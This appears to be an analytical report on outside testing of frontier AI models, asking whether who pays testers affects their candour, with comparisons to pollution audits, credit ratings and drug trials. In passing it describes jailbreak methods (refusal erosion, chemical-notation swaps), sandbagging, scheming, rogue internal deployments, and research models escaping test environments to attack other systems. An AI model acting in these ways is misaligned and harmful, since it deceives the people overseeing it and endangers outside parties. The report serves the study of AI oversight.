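# Commercial contractors and safety nonprofits as testers of frontier AI models

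## Who tests frontier models for their developers

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models before release, and most also bring in outsiders to do some of the testing. Some of these outsiders are businesses that charge a fee, some are nonprofits funded mainly by donations, and a few combine the two. Much of this testing is voluntary. Apollo Research (2026), itself one of the testers, describes several companies as having chosen to let outsiders in before release, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that developers also choose which outsiders to let in. A developer therefore usually picks its outside testers, decides what they may see, and often has a say in what they may publish. People disagree about whether these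 testers can be relied on to report what they find, and whether it matters who pays them.

In a typical pre-release test, the tester signs a non-disclosure agreement and the developer gives it access to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at some point in training. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company sometimes also provides its own test results, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, or the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The tester reports its results to the developer, which summarises them in a system card, the document it publishes alongside the model. The tester may also publish a fuller report once the developer has reviewed it.

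Until recently, developers often gave testers the final checkpoint shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company's own staff may use a model for a long time before release, and some of the worst failures could happen during that time.

### Four kinds of work

"External testing" covers several different jobs, and a developer can truthfully claim it after commissioning only the narrowest.

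Red teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the usual techniques in its report on third-party assessments. A tester may write jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training to refuse), try to weaken the model's refusals over a long conversation, or replace ordinary chemical names with a notation that the safeguards fail to recognise. The safeguards must be on during the test because they are the target. A successful attack shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that they work, because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and patience.

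A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially anything dangerous. Safeguards can hide these capabilities, since a model that refuses to discuss a virus may still know a great deal about it. OpenAI has therefore given cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of its models both with and without safeguards. Other testers received the chain of thought so that they could look for sandbagging, where a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms. Well-known measures include the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the "time horizon" of the nonprofit METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In a less structured method, OpenAI has subject experts try their own biological scenarios on a model trained to refuse nothing, then score how much it would help a novice compared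 with an expert like themselves.

In a review of methods, outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of designing their own. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and which a malicious user might therefore retrain into something dangerous. OpenAI did the retraining itself, because few organisations outside the large labs have the equipment, and asked outsiders to criticise the procedure over several weeks. It changed the procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. METR was one of the reviewers, and its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) also records a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. A good reviewer can spot, for instance, that a hacking exercise rewards puzzle-solving more than the ability to break into real systems. But the Frontier Model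 Forum concedes that someone who only reads about a test will miss the errors that appear when it runs.

An audit checks a company's safety claims against evidence, normally by a written standard and with access to non-public records. People use the word loosely, but METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude should not be considered an audit. A non-disclosure agreement covered all of the work, METR had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies, no one had formally agreed that the findings would be considered in release decisions, and METR had too little access for a proper evaluation. Its later work comes closer to an audit. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators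 had previously had.

Developers hire outside specialists for a good deal of work that isn't meant to produce a public verdict, such as designing a test for internal use or adding staff in a busy month. The Forum calls this "supplementation". Much of what commercial contractors do is probably supplementation, but most of the contracts are private, so it is hard to be sure. This complicates comparisons between types of tester. If nonprofits publish their findings and contractors don't, the contractors may be less candid, or the developer may have hired them only to report internally.

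### The testers

Consultancies supply specialists by the project. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting network, is the most familiar. In system cards from 2025, Anthropic credited it with helping to build tests of whether Claude could assist with biological weapons. Deloitte's partners own its member firms, and testing AI models is a very small part of what those firms sell.

Security firms approach models as professional hackers would. Irregular, a venture-backed company, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks and published its own assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI listed it under its former name, Pattern Labs, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025).

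Crowdsourced platforms and bug bounties pay strangers for the failures they find. Almost no one else in the trade is paid this way. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000, through the bounty company HackerOne, for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden topics. Gray Swan, another company, runs public contests in which people compete to break models. Humane Intelligence PBC is also a company. Its chief executive, Rumman Chowdhury, earlier co-founded the similarly named Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit known for public red-teaming events.

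Data-labelling firms employ many people to write and grade training examples for models, and the same people can write attacks to test them. Scale AI sells both services. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in June 2025, so another developer that hires Scale to test an unreleased model is hiring a firm partly owned by a competitor.

Safety nonprofits exist to reduce risks from AI and have no owners to pay. METR studies AI agents, which are models that act with some independence on a computer, to judge whether their developers are on course to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, does comparable work on biological risk.

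Hybrids combine a safety mission with investors, a product or both. Apollo Research, which specialises in "scheming" (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), began under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that lends a project its legal status. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose that directors must weigh. It said it made the change because demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It now has investors and a separate product team, and reserves certain board seats for directors with a mandate to put the mission first. Its product is Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents (Apollo Research, *About Apollo*). Transluce remains a 501(c)(3), the American legal category for a tax-exempt charity, but its website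 offers a product, Docent, for analysing how AI agents behave.

Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release, but this report's comparison of contractors with nonprofits does not include them.

These labels conflate legal form, source of income and mission, which don't always go together. Legal form determines who may take the profits and what directors must consider. Source of income determines who can hurt the tester by ceasing to pay. Mission is what the staff are trying to achieve, and neither of the other two guarantees it. Apollo changed its legal form but kept its stated mission, and philanthropy still pays for part of its research. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and some decline, so a nonprofit may earn fees from a developer and a company could in principle work for free.

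Goodfire is a commercial company, but that label doesn't reveal the ties it has had with two rival developers. It works in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and in November 2026 it became one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer for weeks or months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

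### From GPT-4 to the embedded evaluators

In early 2023 OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test early versions of GPT-4. The team could not retrain the model and did not see the version released to the public. The following year Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 before release and published evidence that frontier models can scheme. By the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was coordinating outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattack. That December the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of testers that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's report on four developers followed in spring 2026. News then broke that OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts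 AI models. In September both Anthropic and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the terms much narrower than the promise.

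### What counts as candour

Candour here means how fully a tester's publications report what a developer might prefer to leave out. Outsiders cannot observe a tester's honesty directly, but they can check its publications for five such things.

1. Adverse findings appear in the report. METR, for example, wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", that is, to run without their developers' knowledge or permission.
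2. The report states the limits of the test: which version of the model the tester had, for how long, and what it could not try. OpenAI did this on the tester's behalf in 2023, when it wrote in the GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgment would need further experiments on the final model.
3. Where tester and developer read the evidence differently, the report records the disagreement.
4. The tester publishes in its own name. METR and Irregular did so on GPT-5, and Apollo on o1. When the only account is a paragraph in a system card, the developer has chosen the words.
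5. The tester discloses its working terms, including who paid, what access it asked for and did not get, and who could cut the text. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out such terms before the work had begun.

Testers themselves want much the same. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for public release of findings, methods and terms, and for evaluators to be free to say where they disagree with company employees' conclusions. It also says that frontier developers should not own embedded evaluators or do other significant business with them. As it operates now, Scale AI would fail the condition on business ties and arguably the one on ownership.

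The count is a crude measure. A low count is weak evidence that a tester held something back, because the tester may have found nothing alarming or the developer may have redacted part of the text. A high count can also mislead, because a disclosure may be accurate and still omit what matters. For example, one question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer. Bak-Coleman notes that someone who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

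## What incentives predict about candour

A tester that finds something embarrassing in a model can report it plainly or soften it. It can soften the finding without saying anything false, by choosing a milder verb, putting the worst result in an appendix, or not following up a worrying lead. Economists have studied this choice most closely in credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a bond is to default and are usually paid by the company selling it. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI testing.

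### The cost of candour

Suppose that a tester cares only about its own future, and let V be the value to it of further work with the developer. The developer may be likelier to renew the arrangement after a soft report than after a critical one. Against that, outsiders may discover that the tester softened its report, and its reputation will then suffer. Softening pays when

(chance of renewal after a soft report − chance after a critical one) × V > chance of exposure × loss of reputation

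The left side is what candour costs the tester. The right side is what softening costs it on average.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is $4 million and the chance of renewal is 0.9 after a soft report and 0.6 after a critical one. Candour then costs the tester an expected 0.3 × $4 million, or $1.2 million. If a soft report has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, candour is the better choice only when the reputational loss from exposure would exceed $12 million. If the chance is 50 percent, the threshold falls to $2.4 million.

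Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) derive a similar rule in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, an agency studies a bond, privately learns that it looks bad, and proposes a rating. The seller pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. An honest agency therefore earns nothing today but keeps its future profits. An agency that inflates the rating collects the fee, and loses its future profits only if the bond defaults and investors realise that the agency misled them. Inflating is more profitable when the fee exceeds the chance of default times those future profits. This is the inequality above with renewal chances of 1 and 0, and the fee in place of V.

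They also work through a two-period version, in which an agency's reputation is the business it expects next period. If the chance of default is 10 percent, the agency stays honest only when next period's business matters at least ten times as much to it as this period's. A testing firm that expects to be bought, or expects government institutes to take over its work, has less future business to protect.

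### Why a flat fee leaves the incentive in place

A common safeguard is to forbid payment by result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators avoid payments that depend on the outcome, and OpenAI says it never makes payment conditional on a result. If the tester in the example also receives a flat fee, F, it expects F + 0.9V from a soft report and F + 0.6V from a critical one. The difference is still 0.3V, whatever the size of F. The rule therefore removes any reward for softening that comes with the current contract, but not the reward that comes with the next one.

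Bolton and colleagues are more hopeful about flat fees. In their model, an agency has no motive to inflate its ratings if the seller must pay before work starts. But they analyse a single deal, and they concede in a footnote that repeated dealings could restore that motive. Repeated dealings are normal in AI. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, put the average gap between a leading lab's releases at about two months.

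Payment in advance may also lead an agency to choose the cheapest and least accurate method, since it gets its money whatever it does. Bolton and colleagues therefore want someone to oversee the methods too. In AI testing, the result could be an honest report of a shallow test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest paying at milestones, such as when the tester delivers evidence that others can inspect, and accepting the work only if the tester followed a plan approved beforehand.

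### When one client supplies much of the income

A large client affects both sides of the inequality, because candour costs the tester more and exposure puts less of its other business at risk. Suppose a tester expects $10 million of future business, 40 percent of it ($4 million) from one developer, and would lose all its other clients, worth $6 million, if exposed. Candour costs $1.2 million, as before, so it is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. If the same developer supplied only 4 percent, candour would cost $120,000 and the tester would have $9.6 million to lose elsewhere, so candour would be the better choice if the chance of exposure were above 1.25 percent.

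Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, find a similar result for lines of business. In their model, reputation disciplines a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Once complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings when its reputation is good enough. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a tester's reputation, because a lenient report is more valuable when readers trust the tester that wrote it.

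If V counts only testing work, a consultancy such as Deloitte has less reason to soften its findings than a specialist does, because AI testing is a very small part of its business. But V has to include everything the tester hopes to sell to the developer, and a consultancy has many other services to sell. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore proposes limits on the other services an auditor may provide to a company it audits.

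Having many clients also protects a tester less if they would all react the same way to a single critical report. If five such clients each supply 8 percent of a tester's income, the tester is as exposed as it would be with one client supplying 40 percent.

### Testers that take no fee

METR takes no fee from developers, but V is still above zero for it because it relies on free use of their models. METR says several developers keep this access open for its research even when it is not running an evaluation. Without this access, METR could not do much of its main work and would probably lose some of its appeal to donors and recruits. For a nonprofit of this kind, V is the value of access, and the inequality applies as before if a developer is more likely to renew access after a soft report.

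People who probe developers' models risk losing access or facing legal threats, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research. A possible lawsuit gives testers another reason to be less candid, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* treats legal protection partly as a way to stop evaluators softening their conclusions out of fear.

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it at its own discretion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fails here because a bank cannot send its supervisor away for writing a critical report, so the supervisor can be candid without risking removal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that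 evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally, but a group that exists to study unreleased models will find it hard to avoid operational dependence.

Access may also be harder to replace than money. A contractor that loses a developer as a client can look for a bank or hospital that wants its software tested, but a nonprofit that studies the most capable models can get access from only a few companies.

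The best theoretical argument for nonprofits is that their staff care about more than income. Someone who joined to reduce risks from AI loses something by softening a report even if nobody finds out, so their candour does not depend on the chance of exposure. I would add this loss to the right side of the inequality, except that the same mission also raises V.

Staff can tell themselves that they protect the public better by softening a report and keeping their access to the company than by writing a blunt one and losing it. Sometimes they may be right, which makes the temptation harder to resist.

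Donors may push the other way. METR says that hiring is the main limit on its work, and that fundraising partly limits hiring because AI companies pay so much. Its donors' opinions therefore matter. People who give money because they fear AI may be more likely to give again after a frightening result than after a reassuring one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $5 million grant has a 0.9 chance of renewal after an alarming report and a 0.8 chance after a reassuring one. The nonprofit's expected funding would then be $500,000 lower after the reassuring report.

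This argument is about what donors might do, and there is no direct evidence here that they do it. Kalkar and colleagues say testers should not earn more for finding more failures, and a donor who gave more after each alarm would informally be paying them that way. They also think political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain than financial ones, which disclosure and recusal can manage. Kalkar and one of the three colleagues, Chowdhury, are affiliated with a company, Humane Intelligence PBC, so they are not neutral between companies and nonprofits.

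The pressures from developers and donors do not necessarily cancel out, because they affect different parts of a report. A developer cares most about how the report describes its own conduct, while a worried donor may care more about how dangerous the technology looks. A report saying that AI is becoming dangerous but that the developer is handling it responsibly could please both. Some people in the safety movement would object. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by someone who fears extinction from AI, argues that evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo ended up helping AI companies. If many donors come to agree, a nonprofit that goes easy on developers could lose funding.

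### A contractor's reasons to be candid

The usual defence of paid testers is that they would lose business if people stopped believing their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which would allow both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, holds that an auditor's reputation rests almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents a formal model in which reputation keeps ratings sound even though the rated companies pay for them. The remaining distortion in the model is that whoever buys a rating need not reveal it.

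Contractors can also show their skill by finding flaws. A security firm that breaks a model's safeguards has something to advertise, while one that finds nothing may look as if it did not try hard enough. This incentive for candour is strongest for flaws that the developer can fix before release, since the developer can then announce the flaw and the repair together. A finding that the release should wait, or that the company cannot monitor its own systems, is much less welcome. A firm can also show its skill to the developer in private, without the public learning anything.

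The reputation argument is weaker when a tester has to impress two audiences. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows that a certifier's profit rises and then falls as its reputation for accuracy grows. Accuracy attracts sellers of good products, but past some point it drives away too many sellers of bad ones. A certifier that worries about its reputation may therefore choose to be less accurate. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) describes a "double reputation", in which a rating agency is credible to investors but privately known to issuers as lenient. Frenkel expects this in markets with few issuers. Frontier AI has few developers, and they know their testers far better than the public does.

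### Shopping for a lenient tester

Kalkar and colleagues argue that when developers can shop around, testers have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. They compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. Bolton and colleagues quote Brian Clarkson, then president of the rating agency Moody's, who acknowledged in 2008 that there was a lot of shopping and that the market did not know which agencies had seen a deal but not been hired to rate it. Readers of a system card are in much the same position, because a list of the testers a developer used does not show which ones it turned down.

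Shopping for a favourable report misleads people even if every tester is honest. Suppose each tester has a 90 percent chance of recognising a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A single tester will pass the model 10 percent of the time. If the developer can commission several reports and publish only a favourable one, the chance of getting at least one favourable report rises to 19 percent with two testers and 41 percent with five.

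Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can do more harm than one if some investors take published ratings at face value, because the seller can bury a bad rating. Flat fees do not prevent this, so they propose making agencies disclose every rating that a seller commissions. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds that competing agencies are more prone to inflate ratings than a monopolist. These findings do not imply that AI should have a single tester, because in Bolton and colleagues' model two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates.

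AI developers seldom have time to commission five rival reports before a release. They are more likely to shop for testers between releases, based on how each one behaved last time. They can also choose not to hire a tester. As Mowshowitz points out, no one was forcing OpenAI to sign its agreements with embedded evaluators. But according to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A developer that must hire an auditor can still pick a lenient one, so Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a common fund whose administrator chooses the tester.

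A developer that believes its model is safe has a good reason to choose a strict tester, because a pass from one is more convincing. Stahl and Strausz (2010) similarly argue in *Who Should Pay for Certification?* that sellers rather than buyers should initiate certification, because doing so signals the product's quality. One reason Anthropic gives for using outside evaluators is that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, but can let them see the material and share their conclusions. Those conclusions would be of little use if the evaluator were known to be lenient. A developer has the most reason to seek a lenient tester when it doubts its own model or when its audience cannot tell strict testers from lenient ones.

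### How well the premises hold

The weakest premise in the argument from incentives is that developers punish candour. Within months of METR's warning about rogue deployments, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access and OpenAI named it as an embedded evaluator. So METR does not seem to have lost access by being candid. But METR is unusually well known, and a developer that dropped it after a critical report would attract attention. A developer could leave a little-known contractor out of its next system card without anyone noticing. Testers may also soften their reports because they expect punishment, even if the developer would never have imposed it.

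The chance of exposure depends heavily on what is being assessed. Bolton and colleagues assume that once a bond defaults, investors can tell whether the rating agency lied. An AI tester has more room for excuses, because a model may cause harm in a way that the test never covered. Outsiders will catch a lenient report only if something goes visibly wrong and people trace it back to the report. If each step has, say, a 30 percent chance, the chance of exposure is only 9 percent.

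Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* shows that a rating agency never reveals what it knows if nobody can ever verify its ratings, but that any chance of verification is enough to make a sufficiently patient agency tell the truth. Anyone can try to jailbreak a model after its release, so a contractor that overpraised the model's safeguards may be embarrassed within days. Tests inside a company are harder for outsiders to check. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their research models had broken out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this, but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified it.

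### Predictions

The argument makes several predictions that evidence could refute.

- Testers that publish critical findings should win less repeat work, or get less access, than comparable testers that do not. If critics return just as often, candour costs them nothing and most of the argument fails.
- Dependence should matter more than legal form. A nonprofit that relies on one developer for access should be softer than a company with many unrelated clients. If nonprofits turn out to be more candid however dependent they are, mission probably matters more than the inequality allows.
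- Flat fees should change little by themselves. Reforms that also stop the client from choosing its tester should do more, and an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, tried a package of this kind.
- The same nonprofit should write more bluntly about models whose weights anyone can download, since no developer can take those away.
- Softening should be most common where outsiders cannot check, such as in accounts of a company's internal systems, and least common in jailbreak tests of public models.
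- If donors reward alarm, nonprofits should be slower to publish reassuring results than alarming ones, and their mistakes should tend to overstate the danger. A nonprofit that regularly publishes reassuring results and keeps its donors would be evidence against this.

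## What studies of other paid auditors found

Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment on whether it matters who pays the tester of a frontier model. A simple design would give one checkpoint to several testers, with the developer paying some and a neutral fund paying the rest, and compare their reports. The obstacles are that there are few developers and few capable testers, and all of them would know they were in an experiment. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed what sways evaluators, and when, as a question for further research.

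The closest evidence on paid AI evaluators comes from a simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Language models play the strategy teams of six AI companies, which compete for 40 rounds on published benchmark scores. In one version, the evaluator sells services to the companies it scores. A company can pay to submit its model up to ten times a round and keep the best score, and paying companies also get early information about how new benchmarks weight different skills. In both of the runs that used language models, the gap between a model's published scores and how well it served its users widened slightly. Dave and colleagues acknowledge that two runs can only suggest a direction. The simulated evaluator never has to decide whether to soften a finding, so the simulation offers little evidence about candour. The best evidence on candour comes from other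 industries.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to file an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, usually a private firm, which visited three times a year to sample air and water and sent the readings to the plant and the state regulator. The rules barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the audits were widely distrusted. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the samples.

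In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change the audit system for some plants. A lottery put 233 of the 473 eligible plants under a new four-part set of rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old rules.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. It could no longer dismiss a strict auditor or shop for a lenient one.
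2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the real cost of the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

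Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. These visits showed that auditors there had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors had also avoided attracting attention by reporting false readings just under the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

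The new rules made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some false reporting continued, as 39 percent of auditors' particle readings under the new rules still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. This is probably the study's most useful result for anyone choosing between contractors and nonprofits, because the same firms, under the same owners, reported more candidly under the new terms. The experiment did not compare these firms with mission-driven auditors, so it doesn't show that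 mission is irrelevant.

About six months after the last audit, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of cleaner water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to about 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1 percent of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came at the worst plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalised violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where a reading was only slightly over. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour where a plant risked a serious penalty. An AI developer that gets a critical report from a tester usually faces no comparable penalty.

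### Why the four parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Some parts would probably fail alone. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would get the work even if a pool paid a flat fee, and backchecks would be weak for the same reason. Random assignment would do little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples. Without any checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant.

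Two results suggest which parts of the new rules made auditors more accurate. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it began for all of them at once, so something else that changed that month could have caused the jump. At plants under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately soon after one of their clients in that group had a surprise visit, presumably because they realised that it could happen again. The data don't isolate the effect of the flat fee. The incentive model predicts that a flat fee alone would change little, and the Gujarat results are consistent with that but don't test it.

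The backcheck is the hardest part to copy in AI testing. The concentration of particles in a chimney has a true value, and a second team with the same equipment can measure it ten days later. Some AI tests can be checked in a similar way. A second team could run the same list of jailbreaks against the same checkpoint and count how many worked, or repeat a sample of hacking tasks. But no instrument can measure whether a company's AI agents could plausibly escape its control, which is the kind of judgment METR made in its report on four developers. A backcheck of that judgment is a second opinion, and two honest experts may disagree. A bonus for accuracy would then reward testers for predicting the checker's opinion.

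The auditors in Gujarat were also inventing numbers, which is cruder than the dishonesty most people suspect in AI testing. A tester could move its worst result to an appendix without reporting anything false, so a check for false results would not catch it.

### Bond ratings before and after the issuer paid

Credit ratings show a subtler kind of softening. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by buying the agencies' books. According to Financial History (2015), cheap photocopying undermined this business because investors could get the ratings from others who had paid. Moody's started charging bond issuers instead, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed four years later, in July 1974. In between, the two agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

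Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the economy cannot easily explain the change.

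Ratings rose by an average of about 20 percent of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The rise occurred only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, whereas a general loosening of standards would have raised the other ratings too.

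A higher rating can still be accurate. An issuer that pays an agency has a contract with it and may share information that it would not give an agency working for investors. Bonsall (2014) studied the same switch and found that companies tended to have higher profits later when issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic about them. Some of the extra optimism may therefore have reflected good information. Similarly, an AI tester on good terms with a developer may see unreleased models and internal records that a hostile tester would not.

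Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with a longer relationship with their rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default any less often. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds. Clients learning to game an agency, or putting pressure on it, would explain this pattern better than an agency coming to know a sound company well.

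In 2011 Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency paid by issuers and from one paid by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues, the two ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake. This matches the prediction that dependence on a client matters, not just being paid by one.

Having investors instead of issuers pay for credit ratings replaced one source of bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency whose customers are investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so investors seeking higher yields benefit when a risky bond gets a good rating.

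AI testing could not easily make that move anyway. Thousands of investors want to know whether a bond is safe, and an agency can sell all of them the same rating. A candid report on an unreleased model mainly benefits the public, who will not subscribe to it. Ratings are also grades on a common scale, so a researcher can detect an average shift of a fifth of a category, but could not detect a shift of that size in the prose of a test report.

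The method used in the credit-rating research would transfer to AI testing better than its numbers would. If two testers with different funding sources assessed the same model for the same risk, each report could serve as a benchmark for the other, as Moody's ratings did for S&P's. Few published reports can be compared this way. For example, METR and Irregular both reported on GPT-5, but METR studied autonomy and Irregular studied cyberattacks.

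### Drug trials and the right to ask the question

Medical researchers have compared for-profit with nonprofit money directly, over hundreds of trials. Paul Ridker and Jose Torres of Harvard Medical School surveyed 349 consecutive randomised trials in cardiovascular medicine that three leading journals published between 2000 and 2005. They recorded who had funded each one and whether it favoured the newer treatment over standard care. MDedge's *Industry-Funded CV Trials* gives these shares:

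| Trials favouring the newer treatment | Nonprofit funding | Joint funding | For-profit funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials with a known funder | about 50% | 56% | over 67% |
| Drug trials | 39% | 54% | 65% |
| Device trials | 50% | 69% | 82% |

The figures for devices come from only 38 trials, but the order is the same in every row. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* shows a similar pattern in more recent trials. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92 percent of the trials that industry alone funded and in 80 percent of those it funded jointly with others.

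The fullest survey is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, which draws on 75 papers and pools the results of earlier comparisons. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the evidence for the first figure as moderate and for the second as low. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, and their results were inconclusive.

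Industry's studies scored no worse than others on the usual checks of method, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did. Someone who checked only whether an AI tester had followed good procedure could miss this kind of bias.

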